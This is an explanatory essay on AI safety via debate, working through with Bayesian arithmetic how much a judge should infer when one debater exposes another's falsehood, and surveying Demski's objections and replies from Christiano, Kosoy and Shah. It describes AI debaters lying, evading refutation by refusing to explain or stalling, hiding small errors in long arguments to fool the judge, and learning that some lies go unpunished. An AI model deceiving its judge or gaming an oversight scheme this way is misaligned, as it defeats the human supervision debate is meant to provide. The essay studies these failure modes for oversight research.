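# Why winning an AI debate by catching a lie is weak evidence of who is right

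## How an AI debate works and where the problem arises

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge who knows less than they do or is less capable, and the verdict is used to choose an answer or to train the systems. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Most experiments since then have used debate to help a judge answer questions, but some teams have also trained models on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such effort at Google DeepMind.

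A debater can win by showing that its opponent said something false, even though the opponent may have been defending the right answer. Deciding debates this way seems fair and may even be good training.

Debate is useful because people cannot check everything an AI system produces. A person can demonstrate some tasks and can grade others without being able to perform them, such as a robot doing a backflip, an example from Irving and colleagues. But some answers have flaws too subtle for the person to find. A second AI system could point the flaws out, but the person may not be able to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so somebody has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Debate turns this regress into a game. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives as examples an AI system working in computer security and another coordinating a large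 set of industrial robots, and it compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. Kenton and colleagues likewise argue that debate is most useful where nobody has the correct answers, since anyone who had them would simply train on them.

### The game and its central claim

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
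3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues' sample instruction is that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing, and a follow-up article, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), keeps nearly the same wording. Neither version specifies how the judge should treat a debater who said several useful true things and one false one.

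Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, the designers can stop the game at step 2 and use the model's answer without any debate. In the original design, then, the verdict serves as a training signal.

The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater that lies will tend to lose, and training will push it towards honesty. Irving and colleagues hope for something stronger, that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the central claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

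Early evidence for debate came partly from an informal game between people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat and draws a small rectangle around its green eye. Bob has to say dog, so he calls the green patch a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to defend each lie with another that fits the picture less well, until the two disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it. The honest player usually won. This is weak evidence about AI systems, because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, and OpenAI reported limiting how fast the judge could ask for information so that the liar had a fair chance.

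The central claim is also only about how hard it is to refute a lie. Even if it is true, refuting one debater's lie might give little reason to believe the other debater's answer.

### A refutation that decides a debate

The paper's main example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that, and Alice would win if Bob had no answer, but he replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. In the 2018 version, the debate continues until one side thinks it cannot change the judge's mind again and resigns. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the debater for Alaska has no further reply, and Bali wins.

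Bob's reply produces an exposed falsehood, a false statement by one debater that the other has shown to the judge's satisfaction to be false. It decides the debate because the judge already preferred Bali and the passport was the only objection to it. Alice's error was material, meaning that correcting it removed support that her answer needed. The judge can decide the debate without forming any view of Alice's character, and she may never have heard of expedited passports.

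The debate also leaves out most of the considerations about the two places, such as the beaches, the flights, the jet lag and the time of year. Irving and colleagues picture the full case as a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and each debate follows a single path through it. They think one path can be enough if the debaters are strong. A strong Alice would have picked her best objection to Bali, so if that one fails, the others would probably have failed too. We can't infer this when the debaters are weak. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* concedes that the answers will get worse if debaters are bad at predicting which debates they would win, because they will miss important arguments. A judge who watches a weak Alice lose on passports learns little about Bali beyond the fact that the passport objection was bad.

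In a variation on the same example, Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii. Under the paper's rule, Bob should win because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. That rule may be sensible for training, but a judge who follows it has not found out whether Hawaii is the best holiday of the three.

### The instruction to punish, and Demski's objection

Elsewhere in the paper, Irving and colleagues go further and suggest discouraging misleading statements by telling the judge to "punish misleading behavior revealed as misleading by the other player", even if the game then fails to answer the original question. They also want it to be enough for a debater to refute one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave, because this lets a short debate stand in for a long one.

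The paper acknowledges that human judges might find this unintuitive. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing point, and the paper proposes to counter this with explicit instructions. But a judge who keeps believing it will sometimes be right about the answer, because the point was sound and was enough to support the answer by itself. The paper makes some allowance for this when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. The debaters would state how confident they are in each piece, and an opponent could attack a weak piece only if the debater who offered it had overstated it.

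Two years later, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2020) started *How should AI debate be judged?* from the simplest instruction for a judge, which is to hear both sides and then choose the answer that seems more likely to be true. Under this rule, called belief-based judging, B does not win just by catching A in a lie. The judge needs some evidence that B's answer is correct.

Demski gives two cases in which catching a lie provides little evidence of who is right. In one, both debaters are performing poorly, as they will early in training. Suppose Bob says Bali has no rainy season, and Alice shows that it has one. Suppose Alice has also said that Alaska is warm in January, but Bob, who is no better a debater than she is, didn't challenge it. Both debaters say false things regardless of who has the better answer, and whose falsehood gets caught is partly luck.

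The other case arises late in training, when the first debater nearly always tells the truth and the judge knows it. If the second debater then catches the first in an outright falsehood, Demski finds it unclear what the judge should conclude, since the falsehood may be a mistake that is irrelevant to the first debater's overall answer. For example, if Bob gets the name of Bali's airport wrong, Alice can prove it beyond dispute, but the mistake doesn't change how good a holiday in Bali would be.

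Demski still thought that a judge who ignores such errors trains debaters badly, and he went on to examine rules that penalise the falsehood itself.

### Belief about the answer, reward for conduct

The two positions are compatible, because a verdict can serve two purposes. It can record the judge's belief about which answer is correct, in which case an exposed falsehood should count only as far as it makes one answer more or less probable. It can also reward conduct, which shapes how the debaters argue next time. A judge may then have good reason to mark a debater down for a falsehood that doesn't affect which answer is correct, much as a mathematics teacher takes off marks for a bad step in a proof whose conclusion is true. The 2018 instruction is about reward, and Demski's remark about catching a liar is about belief.

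The problem arises because a debate normally has a single verdict. If the judge rules against Bob over the airport, the ruling may be just the training signal the designers wanted, but anyone who takes it as holiday advice will go to Alaska. Irving and colleagues saw part of this problem, warning that when debaters play well but imperfectly, their behaviour will depend critically on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much the judge values a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out.

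Researchers have not settled on one use for debate. In most experiments, they run debates between already trained models and count how often the judge picks the correct answer, which tests whether the judge ends up with the right belief. Kenton and colleagues used the verdict as a reward in their training runs, but they had the judge decide whether the final answer was correct rather than whether the reasoning was, so the reward was meant to follow the judge's belief about the answer.

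### Lies, mistakes and assigned sides

"Catching a lie" is a loose phrase in these debates. A lie is a statement that its speaker believes to be false, but the judge usually sees only that the statement was false, and it could have been an honest mistake. With AI debaters, the distinction can be hard to apply at all. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* separates misleading behaviour from intentional deception because a system trained on human data may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highly.

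A debater that wants to win has a motive to defend its earlier false statements, whether they were lies or mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore consider using a new pair of agents at each step, so that a later agent gains nothing by defending an earlier agent's lie or "unintentional misstatement". They also consider letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes. They say this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps not trivial to refute in front of the judge.

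Experiments mostly ignore whether debaters believe what they argue. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that studies using questions with known answers equate lying with defending the wrong answer. Many papers therefore call the debaters "honest" and "dishonest". "Correct-side" and "wrong-side" are safer names, because a debater can say false things while defending the correct answer, and its opponent can mislead with true statements. Carro and colleagues add that a wrong-side debater that believed its answer might argue as effectively as its correct-side opponent, which would undercut the central claim.

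In the first machine experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that could see only the pixels the programs revealed. One program, the "liar", had to commit to a wrong digit. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels picked at random, and the correct side won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. The debaters could reveal only real pixels from the image, so the liar could not make a false statement after naming its digit, and no debate was decided by catching one.

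That experiment assigned the sides in advance, which the full proposal does not do. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues stress that debaters choose what to argue for and may both choose the same answer. Experimenters have mostly kept to assigned sides, because they want to see whether the correct side wins:

- Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave their debaters a correct or an incorrect answer at random.
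- In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) one model accuses the culprit of a detective story and the other accuses an innocent suspect.
- The debaters' instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbid them to concede or to abandon their statement.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial exception called "open debate". One debater argues for the answer the same model would give if asked the question directly, and its opponent argues for the other answer.

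What the judge can infer depends on whether the debaters choose their answers or are assigned them at random. When they choose, the choice itself is evidence, because a capable debater that goes first will take the best answer it can find, and if the second has to give a different answer, it will probably be stuck with a worse one. Demski worried that a judge who knew this would forgive the first debater too much. Random assignment removes that evidence, and he agreed in the discussion under his post that it greatly reduces his problem with belief-based judging. He also noted that it rules out an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth, since one of them has to defend a false position. Two questions remain for the judge: whether false claims usually come to light when the debate runs long enough, and how often the correct side is caught saying something false.

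## How much an exposed falsehood should change a judge's belief

An exposed falsehood is evidence about the answer only if opponents catch debaters defending the wrong answer more often than those defending the right one. If they catch both equally often, the exposure should not change the judge's belief about who is right.

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest to use with odds. A judge who thinks Bali and Alaska are equally likely to be the better holiday has odds of 1:1. A judge who thinks Bali is three times as likely has odds of 3:1, which is a probability of 75%. When Bob, who is defending Bali, catches Alice in a falsehood, the judge should multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio:

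> odds for Bob's answer afterwards = odds before × P(Alice caught | her answer is wrong) / P(Alice caught | her answer is right)

P(X | Y) means the probability of X if Y is true. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) treats the likelihood ratio as a measure of how informative a piece of evidence is. When the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the judge's belief.

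The ratio can be close to 1 even when catches are common. Suppose Bob is a much better debater than Alice, and he catches her 90% of the time when her answer is wrong and 80% of the time when it is right. The ratio is then 1.125, so a judge who started at even odds should give Bob's answer a probability of only 53%. These rates and the others below are illustrative; actual rates have to be measured in experiments, such as those with human judges.

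### Poor debaters and skilled debaters

Suppose both debaters argue poorly, as they will early in training. Bob catches Alice in a falsehood 60% of the time when her answer is wrong and 50% of the time when it is right. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so when Bob proves that Alice said something false, the judge should raise the probability that Bob is right only from 50% to 54.5%.

The judge may also know that Alice caught nothing false in what Bob said. That is a second piece of evidence. At the same rates, Bob gets through a debate without a catch 50% of the time when he is right and 40% of the time when he is wrong, which gives a ratio of 1.25. Multiplying 1.2 by 1.25 gives odds of 1.5:1, so Bob's answer is now at 60%. (This assumes that, once we fix who is right, a catch against one debater makes a catch against the other neither more nor less likely.)

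Now suppose both debaters are skilled. Bob catches Alice in a falsehood 50% of the time when her answer is wrong but only 2% of the time when it is right. A catch is therefore 25 times as likely when she is wrong, so it should raise the judge's belief in Bob's answer from 50% to 96%.

The judge sees the same thing in both debates. The evidence is much stronger with skilled debaters because they almost never say anything false when they are right, even though opponents catch them less often than poor debaters when they are wrong. To decide how much a catch should count, a judge should therefore find out how often debaters say false things when they are arguing for the correct side.

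If each debater catches the other in a falsehood, the two catches cancel and the judge returns to even odds. This holds only if the same rates apply to both debaters, which is reasonable to assume when they are copies of one model. If Alice is skilled and Bob is poor, a double catch still counts heavily against Alice. Her falsehood has a likelihood ratio of 25 against her, while Bob's has a ratio of only 1.2 against him, so the judge should give Bob's answer a probability of about 95%.

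### Other answers, long debates and confident judges

Those calculations assumed that either Alice or Bob was right, but in the original game both may be wrong. Suppose the judge starts with a probability of 30% for Alaska, 30% for Bali and 40% for somewhere else. Bob catches Alice 50% of the time if Alaska is wrong and 10% of the time if it is right, and he does catch her. To update, the judge multiplies each starting probability by the matching catch rate:

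| Best holiday | Before | Chance that Bob catches Alice | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 30% | 10% | 3% | 8% |
| Bali | 30% | 50% | 15% | 39% |
| Somewhere else | 40% | 50% | 20% | 53% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 38%. Alaska is nearly ruled out, but Bali has risen only to 39%, and the judge should think it more likely than not that both debaters are wrong. Catching the lie is evidence against Alaska, but it doesn't help the judge choose between Bali and Hawaii. Experimenters avoid this problem when they give the debaters two answers, one of them correct.

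Longer debates also give careful debaters more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a careful debater makes twenty statements, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An opponent with time to check every statement will usually find an error, even if the careful debater is right about the question being debated.

Suppose wrong-side debaters make errors in 10% of their statements and right-side debaters in 5%. In a debate of one statement, an error has a likelihood ratio of 2. In a debate of twenty statements, wrong-side debaters make at least one error 88% of the time and right-side debaters 64% of the time, so the ratio for "at least one error" is only about 1.4. At forty statements it is about 1.1.

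The judge can do better by counting Alice's errors. If Bob has checked all twenty of her statements and found exactly one error, that is evidence in her favour. Exactly one error turns up 38% of the time at the correct-side rate and 27% of the time at the wrong-side rate, so a judge who started at even odds should now give Alice's answer a 58% chance of being right. A judge who knew only that Alice had said something false would have lowered that chance below 50%.

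The judge may also start far from even odds. When debaters choose their own answers and the one who goes first is nearly always right, the judge might be 95% sure of Alice's answer before the debate, which is odds of 19:1. If Bob then catches her in a falsehood with a ratio of 5 against her, the odds fall to 19:5, which still gives her answer a probability of 79%. The ratio would have to exceed 19 before the judge should favour Bob.

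Late in training, the ratio is also hard to estimate because skilled debaters rarely say anything false. The ratio would be 5 if the catch rates were 0.5% for wrong-side debaters and 0.1% for correct-side ones, but 1 if both rates were 0.1%. A judge might need to see thousands of debates to find out which ratio is closer to the truth.

### Lost support and lost trust

So far it hasn't mattered what Alice's false statement was about. When Bob refutes a statement, he removes whatever support it gave her answer, and he may also lower the judge's trust in her other statements.

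It is easy to calculate how much support an answer loses from a refutation when its arguments are independent, meaning that each adds the same weight whether or not the others succeed. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and Alice has two such arguments for Alaska, each of which multiplies the odds by 4. Together they bring the odds to 16:1, or 94%. If Bob then completely refutes one of them, the odds fall to 4:1, so the judge should still think Alice's answer is 80% likely even though Bob won that exchange.

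Alice might instead offer a chain of argument in which every step is necessary. She says that a cheap flight to Alaska leaves on Friday, that the judge can reach the airport in time, and that the money saved will pay for a much better hotel. Suppose the whole chain multiplies the odds by 16. If Bob shows that there is no flight on Friday, the rest of the chain is useless, and the odds go from 16:1 back to 1:1.

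The judge therefore has to work out how Alice's statements fit together before deciding how much a refutation weakens her case. If she gives twenty independent arguments, an error in one leaves the other nineteen unaffected. But a chain of reasoning becomes less reliable as it gets longer. A chain of twenty steps, each with a 5% chance of error, contains at least one error 64% of the time, so the judge should give it less weight even before Bob finds the error.

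Even if a false step breaks the chain of reasoning for Alaska, the judge should only return to the belief they held before hearing the argument. The false step is no reason to think that Alaska is the worse holiday, unless Alaska could be better only if that step were true. Concluding that a claim is false because an argument for it is bad is called the "argument from fallacy". As Fallacy Files' *Fallacy Fallacy* explains, calling an argument fallacious means that its premises don't support its conclusion strongly enough, which leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

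The effect of lost trust depends on how much the judge was relying on Alice's word. Hahn and colleagues model a source's report as depending on both whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable, much as the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann did in 2003. The judge calculates how probable the report would be from a reliable source and from an unreliable one, then averages the two probabilities, weighting them by how likely the source is to be reliable.

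Suppose Alice's surviving argument is a report that the judge can't check. A reliable debater would make the report if and only if Alaska were better, while an unreliable one would make it half the time either way. The judge is 60% sure that Alice is reliable. The probability of hearing the report is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if Alaska is better, and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is not. The factor of 4 could have come from this ratio, 0.8 / 0.2.

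Next, Bob catches Alice in a falsehood about something else. Suppose opponents catch reliable debaters in a falsehood 10% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The judge's trust in Alice then falls from 60% to 33%. With this lower trust, the same calculation gives a ratio of 2 instead of 4, and the probability that Alaska is correct drops from 80% to 67%. If the judge stopped trusting Alice altogether, the report would provide no evidence and the probability would be 50%.

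So complete distrust also returns the judge to their starting belief. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) gives the same result for witnesses in court, where a discredited source's testimony has little or no effect on what the fact-finder believes about the hypothesis. Ignoring a witness is different from believing the opposite of what the witness said. Hahn and colleagues do allow for a liar whose statements make the opposite more likely, but only if the liar tends to say the reverse of the truth. A debater with an assigned side isn't like that, because she would argue for Alaska whether or not it was the better holiday.

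Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people combine source and content in this way. They asked 97 sixth-form students to rate short arguments, such as one that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The argument cited either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "excitingnews". Better evidence and a better source each raised the ratings. Together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the Bayesian model predicts when the weight of the evidence is multiplied by trust in the source.

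A judge can accept some of what a debater says with very little trust. If Alice quotes a passage that the judge can look up, or reveals a pixel that the judge can see, an earlier falsehood gives the judge little reason to discount that evidence. But if she summarises a document that only the debaters have read, the judge should discount the summary because of the earlier falsehood.

Discounting Alice's false claim and trusting her less can only cancel the support she had gained. A judge who started at even odds needs other evidence to end up favouring Bob, and the catch itself is such evidence if debaters on the wrong side are caught more often. Suppose Alice still has one argument that the judge has checked, and it puts the odds at 4:1 (80%) in her favour. If both debaters are poor and a catch is 1.2 times as likely when the debater caught is on the wrong side, the catch lowers the probability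 that Alice is right only to 77%. If both are skilled and the ratio is 25, the probability falls to 14%, even though Bob never challenged her remaining argument.

### What a lie suggests about missing arguments

The debater defending the wrong answer is probably caught lying more often. A debater with a true and convincing argument would normally use it, so one who lies probably doesn't have one, most likely because her answer is wrong.

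This is an inference from something the debater did not say. Logic textbooks often list arguments from missing evidence among the fallacies, but Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argue that the strength of such arguments depends on their content. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, give the example of a railway timetable that doesn't list Oxford. A traveller can be confident that the train won't stop there, because timetables list all the stops. The inference would be poor if the list were incomplete.

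Harris and colleagues studied reference letters that praise an applicant only for being punctual and polite. Such praise can lower a reader's opinion of the applicant, even though these are good qualities. Harris and colleagues explain that the reader also notices what is missing. A referee can say that the applicant is good at mathematics, say that he is not, or say nothing about it. Saying nothing counts against the applicant if it is less likely when he is good at mathematics than when he isn't. This will be true if the referee knows how good the applicant is and wants to help him.

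They tested this on 95 undergraduates, who rated whether an applicant called James should get a place to study mathematics. The weak reference said that James was punctual and tried to look smart.

- From a mathematics teacher who had taught him throughout his course, the weak reference lowered the ratings.
- From a tutor who met him once a term, it had no reliable effect.
- From the mathematics teacher after a strong account of James's ability, it raised them.

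Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, used a game that is closer to a debate. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge. One contestant wants the judge to believe that the sticks average more than five inches, the other that they average less, and each may reveal one stick. Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a six-inch stick. Taken at face value, that is slight evidence for "longer". But if this contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four are six inches or shorter, and the average is probably below five.

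Barnett and colleagues analysed answers from 723 people, 67% of whom expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence first. When those people saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's side fell to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants stayed at 50.1. The weak stick counted against the contestant only among people who expected the contestant to show a better one if there was one.

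A debater caught in a lie is like the contestant with the six-inch stick. The judge can infer that the debater had nothing better only if the debater knew which true arguments were available and preferred them to lying. A poor debater early in training may overlook a good argument. And if lies persuade the judge more easily than true arguments do, and opponents rarely expose them, a debater on the correct side also has a reason to lie.

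The judge also can't conclude that Alice had no sound case for Alaska if she made one first and then lied about the weather to strengthen it. Similarly, if a referee praises James's mathematics and then mentions his punctuality, the reader can't conclude that James is bad at mathematics.

The judge must also be able to follow the true argument, and this condition is harder to meet in AI debate. On the hard questions that debate is meant for, the correct side's best argument may be long and technical, so a debater might defend a correct answer with a simple lie. The lie then shows that she lacked a true argument that would persuade this judge, which is weaker evidence that her answer is wrong.

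All of this also requires an actual lie, and the judge usually can't tell a lie from a mistake. Suppose at most one falsehood comes to light in each debate. Wrong-side debaters turn out to have lied in 20% of debates and correct-side debaters in 2%, while each side turns out to have made an honest mistake in 30%. From even odds, the judge should then believe the following:

| What the judge knows about Alice's falsehood | Rate if she is wrong | Rate if she is right | Likelihood ratio | Bob's answer afterwards |
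|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was a lie | 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% |
| It was a mistake | 30% | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| Only that it was false | 50% | 32% | 1.6 | 61% |

Showing that a statement was false moves the judge's belief to 61%, and showing that Alice knew it was false moves that belief to 91%. Courts face a similar question when they decide whether a defendant's lie is evidence of guilt.

Economists have modelled how often people lie when others can catch them. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models a sender who wants a receiver to take as high an action as possible, such as paying a high price, and a receiver who wants the action to match the facts. The receiver can pay to check whether the sender's claim is true. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders with the best facts make precise and truthful claims, senders with the worst facts copy those claims,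 and the receiver checks some of the claims at random. A receiver who catches a false claim can therefore be certain that the sender had the worst facts.

That result depends on senders with good facts having no need to lie. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) study a sender who commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each situation, facing a receiver who detects lies with some probability. They find that the sender lies more as detection becomes more likely. When detection is unlikely, the extra lying fully offsets the improved detection, and neither side ends up better or worse off.

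Their sender has no opponent, so the result doesn't carry over directly to debate. But it does mean a judge can't assume that catch rates will stay the same when opponents get better at exposing lies. Debaters may change how often they lie, which would change the likelihood ratio of a catch.

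## Why a judge might punish a lie that proves little

When the verdict is a training signal, debaters learn how to argue from it. If exposing a lie barely changes the judge's belief about the answer, the liar loses almost nothing by being caught. A debater that gets away with some lies and is barely penalized for the rest will keep lying.

### What a lie costs the debater

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Alice has a 60% chance of winning with her case for Alaska. She could add a false detail, for instance that her hotel has won a national award. If Bob misses it, her chance of winning rises by 10 points. If he exposes it, a judge who uses belief-based judging thinks slightly less of her case and her chance falls by 2 points, which is roughly the effect of a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If Bob catches such details with probability d, Alice can expect to gain

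> (1 − d) × 10 − d × 2 points

This is positive until d reaches 10/12, so Alice does better by leaving such lies out only if Bob catches more than five in six of them.

Now suppose the judge follows the lose-if-caught rule and rules against any debater who turns out to have said something false. Exposure then costs Alice her whole 60% chance, so lying pays only while d is below 10/70, or 14%. The judge could also choose a penalty in between:

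| Points Alice loses if Bob exposes the lie | Lying pays until Bob catches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% of lies |
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 60 (she forfeits the debate) | 14% |

Some researchers reward debaters according to the judge's belief. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes a scheme in which a judge who is 75% confident in A's answer gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. To discourage the debaters from making things up, the designers ask them to back factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. This makes lies easier to catch but doesn't increase the penalty for telling one.

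The forfeit can reward a wrong answer. In the earlier example where both are poor debaters and the judge has checked one of Alice's arguments, Alaska is still 77% likely to be right after Bob exposes a falsehood. A judge who rules for Bob will reward the wrong answer in 77% of debates like this one. The ruling also lowers the reward for everything Alice did, including choosing Alaska. With skilled debaters, a catch is much stronger evidence, so the forfeit would usually favour the debater with the better answer. The forfeit is therefore most likely to reward wrong answers early in training, when false statements are also most common.

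A judge's accuracy doesn't show how well a rule rewards honesty. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring the "agent score difference" instead, the score of an agent arguing for the true answer minus the score of one arguing for a false answer. This is closer to what matters in training, but it compares answers rather than individual statements, so it would go up if debaters arguing for the true answer won more often by inventing hotel awards.

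### Belief-based judging early and late in training

Demski argued that belief-based judging gives debaters poor feedback early and late in training. In his example, debaters argue about the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. A debater should learn to state the sum of each half of the list so that the opponent can dispute one, and to keep halving the disputed part until only two numbers are left.

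Early in training, the judge has no reason to believe either debater. If Alice gives sums for the two halves of the list and Bob says one is wrong, the judge can't trust the sums or the objection. Alice therefore gets no reward for splitting the list, so training doesn't reinforce that method. The problem would remain even if both debaters had already mastered the method, as long as the judge still distrusted them. The judge could check only a few of the sums, which isn't enough to work out the total.

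Demski also complained that a belief-based judge ignores any argument that didn't change their mind. A debater who argues a little better than last time, but still unconvincingly, gets no credit. Julian Michael raises a related problem in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. When both answers are wrong, it isn't obvious which one the judge should prefer to push the model in the right direction. He calls this question a little underexplored.

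Late in training, if Alice always answers first, the judge may trust her too much because she gets to choose her answer before Bob does. The judge then believes whatever she says and assumes Bob's criticisms are probably lies, so Alice hardly needs to respond to them. If Bob proves that she said something false, the judge can excuse it as a mistake that doesn't affect her answer.

The judge may be reasonable to excuse Alice's lie when deciding what to believe. But Alice then learns that she can get away with some false statements, so Demski suspected that complete honesty would not be stable under belief-based judging. Past some point, the feedback would get worse as the debaters became more truthful. Defenders of belief-based judging would then have to show that it works for moderately truthful debaters. Demski doubted that it does, particularly for questions that need long debates.

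### Rewarding the last word or saying nothing

Demski considered two other rules, which differ from belief-based judging in how the judge treats statements that nobody challenges and statements that an opponent refutes.

| Rule | Nobody challenges the statement | The opponent refutes the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-based judging | It counts as far as the judge believes it | It counts against the answer as far as it makes the answer less probable |
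| High-school debate rule | The judge treats it as true | The judge treats it as false, unless someone refutes the refutation |
| Lose-if-caught rule | It counts as far as the judge believes it | Its speaker loses |

He quickly rejected the high-school rule because it rewards whoever speaks last. Suppose Alice has the final turn in the holiday debate and says that the expedited passport office has closed. Bob can't reply, so the judge has to accept her statement, whether or not it is true.

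In Demski's version of the lose-if-caught rule, the first debater to say something the judge thinks is false loses, and the opponent's arguments can help the judge spot it. If the judge catches neither debater, the judge decides based on which side they believe. Demski liked the rule at first because each debater would learn to try to stay honest longer than the other. He then wrote a short comic dialogue to show what was wrong with it.

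AI 1 says the numbers add up to 92 and refuses to support its answer. AI 2 says the total is 91, because the first half of the list adds up to 50 and the second half to 41. AI 1 accuses AI 2 of lying but won't say which figure is wrong. It explains that the judge trusts the first speaker more and that the debate is too short to add up the whole list, so it will win as long as it says nothing AI 2 can refute. AI 1 wins, and the judge still doesn't know whether the total is 92 or 91.

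AI 2 lost because explaining its answer gave it more chances to make a mistake without earning it more trust. Even a careful debater faces this risk, so a rule that punishes any false statement discourages debaters from giving the explanations the judge needs.

A dishonest debater can also avoid exposure without refusing to explain. In the discussion under his post, Demski added that such a debater could argue in a circle too long for the debate to reveal, keep adding steps to a chain of reasoning, or stall until time ran out.

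### Christiano, Kosoy and Shah reply

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, replied to Demski with a rule that depends on how much time is left. If no time is left, the judge makes their best guess. If there is time for more argument and neither debater challenges the other, the judge assumes that each could have defended every statement for almost all the remaining time. Under this rule, a debater who justifies an answer beats one who neither justifies nor challenges, so AI 1 would have to dispute one of AI 2's figures or lose.

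Christiano admitted that this assumption is false early in training. Even late in training, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He wrote that the open research question was basically how much the judge can infer from that.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI experiments in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics problems. The judges had to assume that a claim had no obvious flaw if the other debater left it unchallenged. The experiments showed that a dishonest debater could exploit this assumption by presenting a very large argument with a small error in it. The honest debater might know that there was an error somewhere but be unable to find it, and the judge would then accept the argument.

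Christiano also suggested separating the penalty for a bad claim from the decision on the original question. Under the 2019 rules, a disagreement over a smaller claim led to a new debate, and whoever won that debate won the whole contest. In the newer rules he sketched for Demski, the debaters would then return to the original question and could make new arguments about it. A debater who had made an untenable claim would still eventually be penalized. Bob could therefore be rewarded for exposing Alice's lie about the hotel award without also having to win the argument about Alaska. Christiano gave no details and said he didn't expect the sketch to be clear.

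Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the judge should just give their honest opinion. She suggested making up for the weak feedback early in training by first training the system on human debates and giving it other data about how people behave, so that it could learn to predict the judge. She also proposed assigning one debater to argue for "yes" and the other for "no", so that the judge wouldn't know in advance which was likely to be right. Demski liked this proposal, but reported another researcher's objection that many questions don't have a yes-or-no answer. The best answer to such a question may be that it depends, or that the question rests on a false assumption.

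For open-ended questions, Kosoy suggested that the judge assign a probability to each debater's answer, and that each debater's reward be the probability of its own answer minus that of its opponent's. If both gave the same answer, they would both get zero. Demski objected that such a debate would then contribute nothing to training. Kosoy replied that the debaters would still have a reason to look for answers that earned more than zero, but she accepted that they would have less reason to criticise each other.

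Rohin Shah recommended making the game symmetric by having both debaters answer at the same time, so that the judge can't favour whoever went first. Demski pointed out that the debaters would then be likely to give the same answer, early in training because both are the same model and later because their answers converge. Shah suggested drawing new answers when this happened, or adding a bonus for varied answers and gradually removing it. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work. He also considered letting one debater answer first but hiding the order from the judge, though the debaters might find ways to reveal it.

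Shah later gave the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman an example of debate that combines open-ended answers with assigned sides. The designers sample two outputs from a model and assign a debater to each, so the judge can't tell from the order of speaking which output is better.

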